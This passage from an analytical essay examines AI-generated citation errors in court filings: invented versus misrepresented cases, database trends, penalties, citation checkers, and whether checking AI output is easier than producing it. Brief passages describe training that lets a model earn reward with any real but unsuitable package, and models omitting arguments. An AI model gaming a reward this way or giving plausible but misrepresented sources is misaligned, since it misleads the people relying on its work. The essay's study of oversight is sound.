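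The corrected brief still cited the decision *Perconti* to support the claim that fiduciaries (people with a duty to act for others) usually have a financial stake in the organisation they serve. *Perconti* is about someone using company money for personal benefit. A program can find a false quotation, but the correction had removed the quotation marks, so someone had to read and understand *Perconti* to find the error. The defendants' lawyers did, but they already had reason to be suspicious.

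Charlotin's database can't settle whether there has been a wider shift. It lists ten invented cases and seven misrepresented ones for *Mata*, so the two errors occurred together from the beginning. Some later entries describe the errors in a sentence instead of counting them by type. The entry for a Spanish case from September 2024, for example, mentions only 19 fabricated decisions.

Of the 50 decisions from January 2026, 14 (28%) involved a misrepresented case. By October, 42% of all entries had a misrepresented authority. These figures are weak evidence of a rise, because 50 decisions are a small sample and the October figure covers every year since 2023. The way misrepresentations are recorded may also have changed. Charlotin has built his own citation checker, and in one January entry it found several misrepresentations that the court had not established. If he uses it on more filings,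 the share will go up even if lawyers' behavior stays the same.

Invented cases were the most common error among the database's first 719 entries, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). When the total reached 1,598 in June, Law Gazette (2026) reported that most entries still involved fabricated case law. Courts notice invented cases more easily than misrepresented ones, so the database would be slow to show a shift toward misrepresentation.

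Models that can search might cite unsuitable real sources instead of inventing them. Demir cites the 17% to 33% error rates of legal research tools alongside an earlier study in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. If the two studies are comparable, search reduced errors overall. But they used different questions, and a lower total could still include more misused sources. A direct test would give one model the same questions with and without search and count each kind of error separately.

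Training creates the clearest pressure toward unsuitable packages, because a model rewarded for naming real packages can earn the reward with any real package. When Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues trained two models this way, the larger one lost about four points on coding tests. Unsuitable packages could explain the loss, but so could general damage from retraining. PackMonitor, which only lets a model write names that PyPI lists, left coding scores unchanged. Neither result is strong evidence of a shift toward unsuitable packages, since a model can pass a coding test without choosing an outside package.

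A shift towards less visible errors is therefore plausible, and a few lawyers have made that shift, but nobody has shown it happening across a field. An institution that introduces a lookup could test for it with a small study, in which an expert reads the sources behind a random sample of real citations from before and after the change. If misrepresentations per document rise, the lookup may be causing some harm.

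### Are penalties enough?

Clio argues that lawyers need to follow the existing rules and probably don't need new ones. Lawyers already have to supervise the people and tools that produce work in their name, including typists, junior colleagues and chatbots. Rules written specifically for AI will probably age badly. Clio also thinks the scale of the problem has been exaggerated. It counts about 955 documented American cases among roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000.

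As Clio concedes, the count leaves out errors that nobody caught, and the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used AI. The rate therefore doesn't show how risky it is to file a brief that a chatbot helped to write.

One reason not to rely on penalties is that incidents have kept increasing as penalties have grown. Charlotin told OPB in April 2026 (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*) that he had recently seen ten cases from ten different courts in one day. Wider use of AI could explain the increase even if penalties work, but some lawyers do seem undeterred. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who was told that he had cited an invented case, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

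Penalties are also uneven. In the first 719 entries, Social Science Space found warnings in about 28% and fines in about 19%, and most of the American fines were below $5,000. In August 2026, a federal judge sitting in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-written errors without proper review (Choe-Groves, 2026). The judge took into account that the lawyer understood how serious this was, and warned that another incident could bring sanctions. The decision may well have been fair, but a lawyer deciding whether to spend an hour checking citations can't easily predict the penalty for not checking them.

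Liu and colleagues at Princeton call sanctions reactive and want to change the conditions that lead to the errors. They propose free public access to all case law and shared tools for checking citations. They would also add advice on AI to the materials courts already give people without lawyers. Public agencies could use the Princeton test to compare citation checkers before buying one.

The dispute depends largely on whether the people who fail to check are unwilling or unable to do so. A fine can influence a lawyer who has Westlaw but doesn't use it. The Princeton proposals, however, are aimed mainly at people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries.

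The proposals would do less for lawyers like the one who signed the Delaware brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He already had training and access to case law, so free case law would not have helped him. An automatic lookup by the court might have caught the fictitious citations before the other side saw them.

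Courts could therefore use structural remedies to catch invented citations and keep penalties mainly for misrepresented ones, which no lookup will find. But the shared tools this relies on may not be good enough yet. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags in the Princeton test were wrong, and a court that sent them all out would give honest filers a lot of extra work. A tool that flags only missing cases and mismatched names would be a safer start.

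A disciplinary order can also help improve the system. Before deciding on a penalty in the Delaware case, Will ordered the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, how the firm had checked the citations and why the quotation marks had been removed but the false propositions left in. The firm also had to describe its written AI policies and safeguards. Investigators ask similar questions after an accident. If courts publish the answers, other firms can learn which check failed, which they couldn't learn from a fine alone.

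### Is checking easier than producing?

Research on supervising AI systems often assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If so, people may be able to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. Citations seem to support the assumption, since looking up a case takes much less skill than finding the right one.

But the assumption is about how hard it is to check an answer compared with producing a correct one. A chatbot can produce a plausible false answer in seconds, and a court may need hours to deal with it. Whether checkers can keep up depends on how much work it takes to check something that merely looks right. Checking a package name takes almost no work, but checking a bug report sent to the curl team takes much more.

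Invented citations often get past the checks in science, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the problem is probably worse in fields with weaker checks, including court filings, government reports and clinical records. This inference is doubtful for court filings because a brief, unlike a scientific paper, has an opponent who benefits from finding a fake citation. Nobody has measured how many invented cases go unnoticed in court filings, so the two fields can't yet be compared.

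Dividing a claim into parts that a weaker judge can handle can make checking easier. The agents in the Princeton study listed each case, quotation and holding in a passage and marked it as correct, hallucinated or pending. The same method could work on a memo that says, "A 2024 audit found that the scheme cut hospital admissions by 12%." A program can look up the audit and search it for the figure. A careful reader with no special training can see whether the figure refers to admissions. Deciding whether the scheme caused the fall takes an expert, but the expert can ignore the other questions.

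A weaker judge can also help when nobody has split the question into parts. In the version of Demir's test where the right holding was sometimes missing, the cheap model pplx-decider answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, against 78.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was also worse at detecting when none of the holdings was right. Yet requiring the two models to agree halved Gemini's wrong citations, because they often failed on different questions.

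Human reviewers are still needed even with a second model. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models in Demir's test is to send more than half the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less. Agreement between models is also less useful when they make the same mistakes, as when five models all invented the same 104 package names.

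Dividing a document into claims also can't reveal what the document leaves out. A list of claims to check would not include the arguments that models dropped in the Harvey research. Law Gazette quotes a commentator on a related difficulty with contracts, where a clause can be real and plausible but wrong for the purpose. Such a clause cites no source that a reviewer could look up.

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can sometimes check the claim itself. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. A proof in Lean relies on earlier theorems much as a brief relies on earlier cases. If it names a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean stops with an error, as pip does for a missing package. If it uses a real theorem to prove something the theorem doesn't support, Lean rejects that too. The same check therefore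 catches both invented and misrepresented sources, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A flawless proof about prime numbers doesn't establish the intended result if the file defines "prime" incorrectly. But the statement and definitions are often far shorter than the proof, so the checker has much less to read. Lawyers can't limit their reading this way, because two judges can read the same decision and disagree about what it established.

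Clinical notes and policy memos have no proof checker or register. If an AI writes in a note that a patient had no chest pain, the only other evidence may be what the patient and doctor remember.

A hospital could create that evidence by recording the consultation and linking each sentence in the note to the moment it came from. A doctor could then check a sentence by listening for a few seconds. The hospital would have to store very private conversations, and some patients would reasonably refuse. For a policy memo, the equivalent is to require a source for every factual sentence. Models would invent some of those sources, but a reader could look them up.
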